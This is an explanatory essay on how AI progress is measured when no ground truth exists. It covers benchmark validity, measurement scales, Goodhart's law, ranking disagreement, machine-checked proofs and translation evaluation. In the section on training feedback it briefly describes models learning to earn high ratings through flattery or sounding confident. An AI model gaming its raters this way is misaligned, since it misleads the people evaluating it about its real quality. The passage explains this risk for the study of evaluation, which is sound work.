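# How AI progress is measured when there is no ground truth

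## What it means to have no ground truth

In AI research, ground truth is an independent standard for marking a system's output right or wrong. For a program that reads handwritten postcodes, the ground truth is the postcode the sender wrote, so researchers can compare two programs by counting their errors. Much of what people now ask AI systems for, such as translations, legal memos, medical advice and research plans, has no such standard, and neither does the question of how capable a system is in general. Researchers and companies instead compare systems using stand-in measures, such as exam scores, users' votes and experts' marks. How much people can conclude from such a measure depends on what it stands in for and how closely the two are correlated.

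Two people who know the rules of chess will record the same result for a game, whatever they think of the play. The result of a computer-checked proof is almost as clear-cut. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks the logic of a proof against basic axioms. No human could read it all. A day later, the Lean community declared the proof correct in a statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the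 intended theorem, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Human judgement was needed only for experts to confirm that the formal statement of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it.

A condolence letter has no kernel, and neither does a five-year research plan.

### Five ways to lack ground truth

Some tasks have many acceptable answers. Two good condolence letters to the same widow may not share a single sentence, and a grader whose answer key held only one would mark the other wrong. Test designers often avoid this problem by narrowing the task. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, scores its software tasks automatically. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's researchers conceding that this tends to make the tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. Tests narrowed in this way still have a ground truth, but they leave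 out part of the work they were supposed to represent.

In other cases a right answer exists, but no one can check it with reasonable effort. Without a mechanical checker, for example, people couldn't feasibly check a proof of 17 million lines for gaps. Answers to questions about hospital records are often hard to check too, because a clinician has to spend time finding them in the notes. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems answer questions that span several of a patient's hospital stays. Outside raters found defects in 61 to 64 percent of the reference answers in its second version, so a system that disagreed with those answers may well have been right.

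Qualified people may also disagree. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises that one careful person is enough to label an objective feature, such as the number of messages in a conversation, but that subjective features need several raters, who will often differ. The raters in *ClinicalBench* reached a kappa of 0.41 when judging the systems' answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More care does not always settle such disagreements. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, considers how flat a mattress must be to count as fully deflated. People and automated checkers can choose different thresholds without either being wrong, and the paper treats their disagreement as a property of the task.

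Researchers usually settle disagreements between raters by deciding on one answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which experts apply written standards to a model's responses, a senior expert decides the items on which they differ, and some hard cases go to a larger group. The resulting "gold" labels are then used to calibrate automated judges. Such decisions can affect many of the labels. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 episodes of AI agents at work, without seeing any automated verdict. They differed on at least one question in 62 of the episodes and settled those differences in a meeting, with written reasons. (The researchers had picked episodes partly by how the automated evaluators disagreed, so an ordinary sample might have produced fewer disputes.) These labels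 were made more carefully than most, but another pair of people might have settled some of them the other way.

The outcome may arrive too late. After five years, a laboratory will know roughly what its research plan yielded, but never what the plan it turned down would have yielded. By then the model that wrote the plan will be long out of use, because models improve quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, recounts that in February 2026 a new leader on METR's best-known chart had an estimate twice that of a model only two months older. The forum post *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* still recommends watching outcomes such as AI usage and economic impact, because they generally mean more than test scores, even though they lag and are harder to measure.

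Finally, the quantity may have no agreed definition outside the tests for it. The main example is "general capability". *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares it to temperature in the early days of the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers made with them gave slightly different temperatures. Physicists could calibrate against freezing and boiling points, and over time they developed a theory of temperature that let them correct both instruments. Lewis argues that measures of AI capability disagree far more than those thermometers did, and that there are few fixed points outside the tests and no theory for judging which measure is more accurate.

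A single task can have several of these problems at once. For example, there are many good research plans, experts will rank them differently, and the results come in years later. Lee expects these problems to grow as AI systems take on tasks that last weeks or months, partly because people struggle to judge each other's work on tasks that long.

### What stands in for the truth

The common substitutes for ground truth each rely on something different. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, typically relies on a stored answer key. Voting sites rely on the preferences of whoever chooses to vote. Expert marking relies on professional judgement, sometimes guided by a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points for each. A model judge is an AI model that does the marking instead of experts, so one system's verdict becomes the standard for another. Composite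 indices combine many benchmarks and treat whatever the scores have in common as capability. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and gives the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. Consistency checks use no outside standard and test only whether a system's answers fit together. Economic figures such as revenue rely on what customers will pay.

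### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is perfectly reliable, because repeating the measurement gives the same result, but the weight it shows is wrong. Validity is whether a number supports what people conclude from it. Even a corrected scale would have a validity problem if its owner used it to measure fitness, since a muscular person and an unfit one can weigh the same. For abstract qualities such as fitness, reasoning or helpfulness, researchers use the term construct validity, which means the degree to which a score reflects the quality and supports the claims made from it.

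Lewis describes the same problem as two hops, one from the measurement to the thing measured and another from there to what people care about. A mathematics test may measure quite well how good someone is at that sort of test question without showing how good they are at mathematics.

The owner of a faulty scale can find the error by weighing an object known to be ten kilos. Without ground truth, researchers have no equivalent of that known weight. They can still study reliability by repeating a test or comparing raters, so they often report how well their raters agree. But raters will also agree if they all make the same error, such as mistaking confidence for accuracy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* points out that statistics of disagreement among evaluators cannot be used to determine which verdict is correct.

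### Better, accelerating, twice as good

Claims about AI progress vary widely in strength, and stronger claims require a more informative scale of measurement. The standard classification of scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British scientific committee had spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members still disagreed widely at the end. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed that measurement is any assignment of numerals by rule, and that the type of scale depends on how much the numbers can be changed without losing what they represent.

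An ordinal scale gives only order. Mineral hardness is Stevens's example: a higher number means a harder mineral, and any new numbering that keeps the order would serve equally well. On an interval scale equal differences in number also mean equal differences in the thing measured, as with temperature in Celsius. One can stretch such a scale and move its zero, replacing each value x with ax + b, where a is positive, and this is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero as well, so only multiplication by a constant is harmless. (Stevens also listed nominal scales, like the numbers on football shirts, which merely label.)

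Temperature shows why the zero matters. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, does not. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 Celsius are still equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. The faulty bathroom scale has the same problem because it adds two kilos to every weight. If a man goes from 80 kilos to 75, it reads 82 and then 77, so the loss is still correct. But two children of 40 and 20 kilos show up as 42 and 22, so the heavier one no longer appears to weigh twice as much.

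Ranking models requires only an ordinal scale, but even a ranking can fail when the ability has several parts. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, involving two Gemini 3 models. One solved about 40 percent of the ordinary problems and 20 percent of the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60 percent of the ordinary problems and 5 percent of the hardest. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much the hardest problems should count.

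To say that progress is accelerating, we have to assume that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 40 to 50 to 60 percent over two years, which looks like steady progress. If the scores only rank the models, their squares rank them just as well. Squaring the scores and dividing by 100 gives 16, 25 and 36, so the gains are now 9 and 11, and progress appears to speed up. If we take square roots of the original scores instead, it appears to slow down. We can't tell from the data which description is right unless there is some reason to think that each point on the original scale represents the same amount of ability. On FrontierMath, which had 300 problems when the post appeared, a jump of 20 points might come from a broad gain in mathematical skill or from one new trick that solved 60 similar problems.

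In November 2026 METR reported that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Comparing two growth rates does not require a true zero, but it does require a point on the index to represent the same amount of capability at every level. Lewis doubts that indices built this way have that property, because the spacing comes largely from assumptions in the statistical model. The confidence interval does not account for this possible problem. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

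Saying that AI is "twice as good" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. The time horizon was doubling, and that doubling is real because minutes have a true zero. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* counts time horizons among the few AI measures with natural units. Lewis replies, in effect, that minutes are natural units of time, which doesn't make them units of capability. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one upgrade would have added more than the whole earlier history of computing, and Lewis takes that as a reason to reject the premise. One could instead accept the conclusion and argue that intuition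 compresses large differences, as the ear does with loudness. Lewis allows for that possibility, and the time horizons alone can't show which view is right.

### When the measure becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Length of hospital stay is a typical example. Good treatment gets patients home sooner, so a short average stay can be a sign of good care. But once managers reward short stays, a ward can lower its average by sending patients home too early, which is easier than treating them better. Some of those patients come back as emergencies. The average still falls, but it is no longer a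 good indication of the quality of care.

The law applies when a measure can diverge from the goal. That can't happen for a chess player who wants only to win, but it nearly always can with stand-in measures, and AI companies have strong reasons to raise their scores on them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic fighting to beat each other's time-horizon scores, on a chart that investors study for signs of where the boom is heading. A company can raise such a score by building a more capable model or by concentrating on the kind of task the test contains, and no one can tell from the score alone how much of a gain came from each.

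The kind of feedback used to evaluate AI models is also used to train them. Developers first train a language model to predict text. In a common method, they then ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A program can supply the score when it can check the result, as with code that must pass a set of tests, and developers also use AI models as graders. This complicates evaluation, because if a model has learned to get high ratings through flattery or by sounding confident, similar raters will tend to rate it highly again when they evaluate it.

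## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

A benchmark can mislead even when no company has tuned a model to it, because its questions may not measure what it claims to measure. Researchers may describe a set of school mathematics problems as a test of reasoning, and readers then take the score as evidence about reasoning. This is justified only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that the problems do measure reasoning. In 2025 a team led from Oxford examined how often benchmark developers argue that their benchmarks have construct validity.

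### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the papers in their own fields and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the construct, the task meant to represent it, the scoring metric, and the claims based on the results.

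Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure. About half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which researchers understand differently. The review's text gives 47.8 percent, but its appendix counts 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which makes 53 percent contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

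Choosing the questions is a sampling problem, because a benchmark can include only a few of the possible ones. For 55.2 percent of the benchmarks reviewed, the designers mapped out the task and deliberately picked at least some questions to cover it. For 17.1 percent, they drew at least some at random, and for 12.3 percent they used only data that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers.

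Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, a paper could present a chance difference as progress. If two models each have an 80 percent chance of getting any question right, their scores on a 100-question test will differ by four points or more about half the time.

Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the review's papers and agreed on 68 percent of answers on average. On whether a paper defined its construct at all, they agreed only 54 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, so the figure of 78.2 percent is weak evidence. Deciding whether a paper reports a statistical test takes less judgement, so the 16 percent figure is probably more reliable. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, including some of the best known.

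Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations. Designers should define the construct precisely and keep unrelated demands, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score. Their questions should represent the whole task. If they reuse an older dataset, they should explain its weaknesses and what they changed. They should test for contamination and hold some questions back, report statistical uncertainty, and study the errors that models make. Finally, they should argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what they say it does, which only 53.4 percent of the papers attempted.

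### Evidence when there is no criterion

Psychologists worked out what such an argument needs long before language models existed. An employer who uses a block-handling test to hire workers can later check whether the scores predicted how well they did the job. Job performance is the criterion for judging the test. A quality like anxiety has no such criterion. A psychiatrist's rating is also fallible and may be no better than the test.

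Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to validate a test when there is no criterion to compare its scores with. In their main example, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. More studies can separate the two. If scores also rise with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and with how badly electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking, anxiety looks more likely. If scores have almost no correlation with the students' career aims, ambition looks less likely.

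Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws linking a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. Researchers can justify interpreting a test as a measure of a construct by finding the pattern of results that the network predicts, including low correlations where the theory predicts none. Even then, they wrote, researchers adopt a construct and never demonstrate that it is correct. People also have to accept the same network. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not, and benchmarks have the same problem when people disagree about definitions.

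A measure can become better than the judgements that first justified it. People initially trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, but the readings turned out to be more consistent than touch.

Cronbach and Meehl described content validity, which requires the items to be a fair sample of a defined universe, and predictive validity, which requires scores to forecast a later outcome. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished convergent evidence, that a test agrees with other tests of the same construct, from discriminant evidence, that it does not agree too closely with tests of different constructs. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, treated all of these as parts of construct validity and added the consequences of using a test. In his view, a bad consequence counts against validity only when it results from a fault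 in the measurement, either because the test leaves out part of the construct or because something irrelevant affects the scores.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### What GSM8K shows about reasoning

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI researchers released in 2021 and recommended for probing the informal reasoning of language models. In a problem of this style, a baker puts 12 rolls in each bag and sells 5 bags in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, and the model has to work out how many rolls he sells. A program marks the model's answer by checking whether it exactly matches the correct one, 180. Each problem therefore has a ground truth, but there is none for whether a high score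 shows reasoning.

There is good content evidence that GSM8K measures performance on grade-school problems. The people who wrote the problems started from varied prompts, and others checked the problems before release. Bean and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is generally valid for this purpose. But it is a narrow sample of reasoning in general, because its problems don't require weighing conflicting testimony or revising a plan when something goes wrong.

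A model with sound reasoning can also give a wrong answer because it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. The GSM8K paper gave its model a calculator to reduce arithmetic mistakes. Cronbach and Meehl recommended studying how people arrive at their answers. In one of their examples, if students' errors on a mathematics test often come from misreading the questions, a low score is not clear evidence that they are weak at mathematics. The GSM8K paper did not analyse errors in this way, although other researchers later did.

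The least demanding test of convergent evidence is a new set of very similar problems. A model that can work out a baker's sales by reasoning should do equally well with a florist's. Bean and colleagues report that scores drop significantly on such new questions and consider contamination the likely cause, so part of the original scores probably came from familiarity with the questions. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same difficulty with coaching. A test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but it is a poor test if coaching improves only the score. Training a model on mathematics problems therefore need not undermine GSM8K, provided the model also gets better at reasoning elsewhere.

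Discriminant evidence would show that GSM8K measures something other than calculation or general knowledge. Cronbach and Meehl square a correlation to find the minimum share of a test's reliable variation that is irrelevant to what it claims to measure. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. Suppose GSM8K scores across many models correlated 0.80 with scores on plain arithmetic problems. At least 64 percent of the reliable variation in GSM8K scores would then be irrelevant to reasoning, if reasoning is defined as independent of calculation. Someone who counts careful calculation as part of reasoning would reject that conclusion, so reasoning has to be defined before the correlation can be interpreted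 this way.

Predictive evidence would show that models with higher GSM8K scores later do better at work that needs reasoning. Such evidence is rare for all benchmarks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 23 benchmarks, about 5 percent, were compared with results from a more realistic setting. The review reports a figure of 31.2 percent, but its appendix shows that this includes 119 benchmarks that reviewers had simply judged realistic in themselves.

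GSM8K became popular, and developers kept whatever methods raised scores on it. Bean and colleagues warn that this gradually fits methods to one test, even when everyone acts in good faith. Regulation can raise the stakes. In a summary of the review, Bean and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". If a regulator took a high GSM8K score as evidence of sound reasoning and approved a system that then reasoned badly about something else, Messick would count the harm against that use of the test. Using the same score to choose a homework helper for ten-year-olds would be much easier to defend.

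### Can any benchmark stand for general ability?

Many benchmarks are presented as tests of broad abilities. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no finite benchmark can stand for general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, then finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues thought researchers were making a similar claim to completeness when they treated ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, as a test of general visual understanding, and GLUE, a set of nine English-language tests, as a test of general language understanding.

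Raji and colleagues' argument against benchmarks that claim to cover "everything" is strongest as a point about content validity. Sampling fairly from a set of tasks requires defining the set, and nobody can do that for "everything". Designers therefore choose tasks based on what data exist and what they consider important, and the score describes performance on those tasks. Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem. Raji and colleagues recommended using benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks and relying more on other methods, such as audits and the study of errors.

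Cronbach and Meehl's work suggests a limit to this argument, because a fair sample is only one kind of support for a general construct. They imagine a psychologist who finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities tests all correlate, and who concludes that intelligence is skill with words. The psychologist has to revise this theory when a block-design test with mimed instructions correlates with them too. The theory could be tested without sampling every mental task, because each new test could contradict it. A claim of general ability in AI could gain support in the same way if scores on existing benchmarks correctly predicted results on quite different tasks. The average score on a large collection of tests does not provide that support by itself.

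### Rankings that hold when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks while accepting much of the criticism of them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he acknowledges that they invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people. An October interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), presents him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers broke the statistical rule of locking test data away and the field advanced anyway.

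In the essay that introduces his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt explains this success by separating scores from rankings. A model's accuracy on one set of images does not carry over to another set, even a similar one, but the order of the models largely does. The best evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to be as different as possible from ImageNet while matching its size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on the new data and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. Unreliable scores may therefore not matter to a researcher who only wants to know which design is better.

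Benchmark scores for language models are unreliable because they depend on how the test is run. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which one model scored anywhere from 74 to 80 percent on the same science questions depending on the settings. On software tasks, changing the program that gives a model its tools moved scores by up to 15 points. The company hosting the model mattered even more, with one model scoring around 80 percent through some providers and below 40 through others. Such differences can easily reverse a ranking when each company tests its own model with its own settings, though they need not change it if they affect every model equally.

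Hardt thinks the old stability of rankings has not carried over to language models. In the ImageNot experiment, all the model designs were trained on the same data. Language models are trained on different and often undisclosed data, so one may do better because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has prepared better for an exam than a stronger one.

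Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) measured how much benchmarks disagree when ranking models, and tested a remedy, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. A post by one of the team, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026), reports an average agreement between benchmarks of 0.52, measured by Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order the same way minus the share they order differently. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks disagree, on average, about which model is better in 24 percent of pairs. An earlier version of the paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), reports strong disagreement even between benchmarks for similar tasks.

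The remedy is to give every model the same extra training on material for the task before testing it. After this training, agreement improved on all 24 benchmarks and became almost perfect among models from the same family. The table of scores also became "essentially rank one", meaning that multiplying one number for each model by one number for each benchmark nearly reproduces the whole table.

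A single quantity seems to underlie the 24 tests, but this result doesn't answer Raji and colleagues. All 24 are existing benchmarks, so the result can't show whether the same quantity predicts performance on work that none of them covers. It also makes discriminant evidence harder to find. If a test called "reasoning" and a test called "knowledge" put models in the same order, the ranking is no reason to think that they measure different things.

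The extra training also changes what the ranking measures. Preparing the models equally helps a laboratory that may want to know which one has the most potential for further development. A hospital that will use a model as it comes wants to know which performs better now, so the better-prepared model may be the right choice.

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt compares to those of voting systems. The order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank over three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the other, for an average of 1.33, while model B averages 1.67. Now add two weak models that do worse than both on the first two tasks but beat A, though not B, on the third. A falls to fourth on that task, which raises its average to 2 and puts B in the lead, although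 neither A nor B has changed. The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that the order of models varied substantially between subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) goes further than Hardt and describes benchmark rankings as inherently fragile. Some of its evidence is compatible with his view. For example, leading vision models often do worse on altered data, but their scores can all fall without changing the order. Its forecasting example is harder to reconcile with his view, because researchers could make the vast majority of methods appear superior by choosing which datasets to report.

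Hardt's defence therefore works best where researchers compare designs under equal training, and much less well for the commercial models that most people want to compare. Even a perfectly reproducible ranking would be reliable without necessarily measuring what the benchmark claims to measure. Schimmack similarly considers replicable results in psychology uninformative without valid measures.

### When every answer can be checked

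In one case from mathematics, the marking is nearly beyond dispute. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The model showed that the equations can develop a singularity, and the proof came with a Lean version that a computer could check.

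Three days later, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, 2026) objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. The declaration agreed that AI could now solve major open problems, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies can now produce solutions faster than mathematicians can absorb them. Within a week, the declaration had over 7,000 signatures.

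A proof checker can establish that a proof is correct, but not how well anyone understands the result. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that even a formally certified answer does not really solve a problem until mathematicians have a proof they can understand and use. The medallists are concerned with this human understanding. In June, over 150 professors had already backed the Leiden Declaration, which raised a different concern. It accused companies of misleadingly using particular mathematical tasks to measure their models' general reasoning, according to Geo.tv's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). This is the same inference as the one from GSM8K to "reasoning", but it is based on much harder problems.

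Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In a reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. He argues that groups of mathematicians can interpret AI proofs as they have interpreted human ones. He may be right, but the number of solved problems can't show whether he is, because it would be the same even if nobody interpreted the proofs.

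In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for new proofs. This would reward something closer to understanding. But proof checkers cannot judge whether an explanation is compelling, so mathematicians would have to rely on expert readers, who may disagree.

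## Judging machine translation

Translation researchers have relied on expert readers for decades, because most sentences have many good translations and no answer key could list them all. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has run public comparisons of systems since 2006. Researchers have changed their evaluation methods several times since then, and in some cases a new method reversed the verdict on the same translations.

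### BLEU

Human evaluation could take months, and researchers had to repeat it for each new version of a system. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU, a quick automatic substitute that became the standard measure for well over a decade. BLEU compares a system's output with one or more professional reference translations and counts the short sequences of n words, called n-grams, that they share.

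For each n from one to four, BLEU computes the precision pₙ, which is the share of n-word sequences (n-grams) in the output that also occur in the reference. Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Tuesday" and a system outputs only the word "the" seven times. Every word would match, giving a single-word precision of 7/7. To prevent this, BLEU uses clipping, so an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision falls to 2/7.

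A system could also reach high precision by writing very little. The output "On Tuesday" matches the reference perfectly as far as it goes. BLEU therefore has a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. For "On Tuesday" it is e^(−2.5), or about 0.08. The full score is the penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions:

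BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Researchers usually multiply it by 100. Here are the scores of two full-length outputs, ignoring capital letters:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Tuesday the panel turned down the plan | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |
| The committee accepted the proposal on Tuesday | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 49 |

The first is a good translation in other words and scores zero. The second reverses the meaning and scores 49.

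BLEU works better on a whole test set than on a single sentence, because the program pools the counts from all sentences. Every system loses some points for wording that differs from the reference translation, but if they all lose about the same number, the ranking can still be right. Papineni (2002) reported a high correlation between BLEU scores and human judgements. But BLEU is a poor test of whether a machine translates as well as a person, because a second human translator would also lose points for choosing different words from the first.

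### The human-parity dispute of 2018

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. The team's paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018), defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the system's translations and their scores for human ones. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time from WMT's 2017 news test, along with an English translation, and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The scores for Microsoft's best system and for professional translations did not differ significantly.

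Noisy ratings make parity easier to reach under this definition, because noise can hide a real difference. But the ratings clearly separated Microsoft's system from older ones, so they were not pure noise.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, took the translations that Microsoft had published and kept only articles originally written in Chinese. Professional translators compared the human and machine versions of either a single sentence or a whole article, and chose the better one or called a tie. When they judged how well single sentences conveyed the Chinese, they preferred the machine 50 percent of the time and the human 41 percent, which was not a significant difference. With whole articles, they preferred the human by a significant margin, 52 percent to 37. When they judged only the quality of the English, they preferred the human version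 in both formats, and the machine's share fell from 32 percent on sentences to 22 percent on articles.

Context matters because some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. A system that translates sentence by sentence may give the same phone service two different names in one article. Each sentence reads well alone, but a reader of the article may think there are two services. Professionals rated both the single sentences and the whole articles, so their expertise can't explain why the preference on meaning changed.

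Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the test's Chinese source sentences. About half had been translated from English, so the system was partly translating English news back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the first language's structure, which makes it easier to translate back. The team had professionals and non-experts rank Microsoft's output, Google's output and a human translation, with the sentences in their original order. The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's on texts originally written in Chinese, but the two did not differ significantly on texts originally written in English. The professionals agreed with each other more than the non-experts did and saw a larger gap between the human and machine translations.

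Microsoft's result therefore held under its own definition, for isolated sentences, many of them easy, that crowd workers rated. It did not hold in the sense most people would understand, that either translation would serve a reader of Chinese news equally well. Toral and colleagues also found important problems in the human translations, so the machine would probably have compared less well with better translators.

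### Marking errors one by one

Crowd ratings remained common at WMT after the dispute. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag and colleagues, 2021) tested them on leading English-German and Chinese-English systems from WMT 2020. Professional translators read whole documents and marked each error under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The rater highlights the faulty words, chooses a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels the error major or minor. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scoring formula, which subtracts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores −7.

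The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers', and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics also agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. Metric developers had been using crowd ratings to decide which metrics were good, so they may have rejected some metrics for disagreeing with ratings that were wrong.

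MQM still contains judgements that nobody can check. For example, five clumsy phrases lower a translation's score as much as one reversed meaning, and another team could reasonably choose other weights.

### How WMT rates systems now

MQM takes a lot of expert time, so WMT now mostly uses a lighter version called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them, then score the passage from 0 to 100. WMT25 used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, and MQM for the other two (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). It used only texts originally written in the source language and showed raters the surrounding document, as the critics of 2018 had recommended.

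Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, while human translations did so for 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. Raters scored Gemini above the human translation from English into Russian, by 83.4 points to 70.5, but below it from English into Icelandic, by 77.6 to 87.5. Kocmi and colleagues caution that these human translations did not receive the editing that a published book or a sworn translation would. Kocmi told Slator in an interview that the translators work under time pressure and are not allowed to start from machine output, and he called claims of human parity unreliable.

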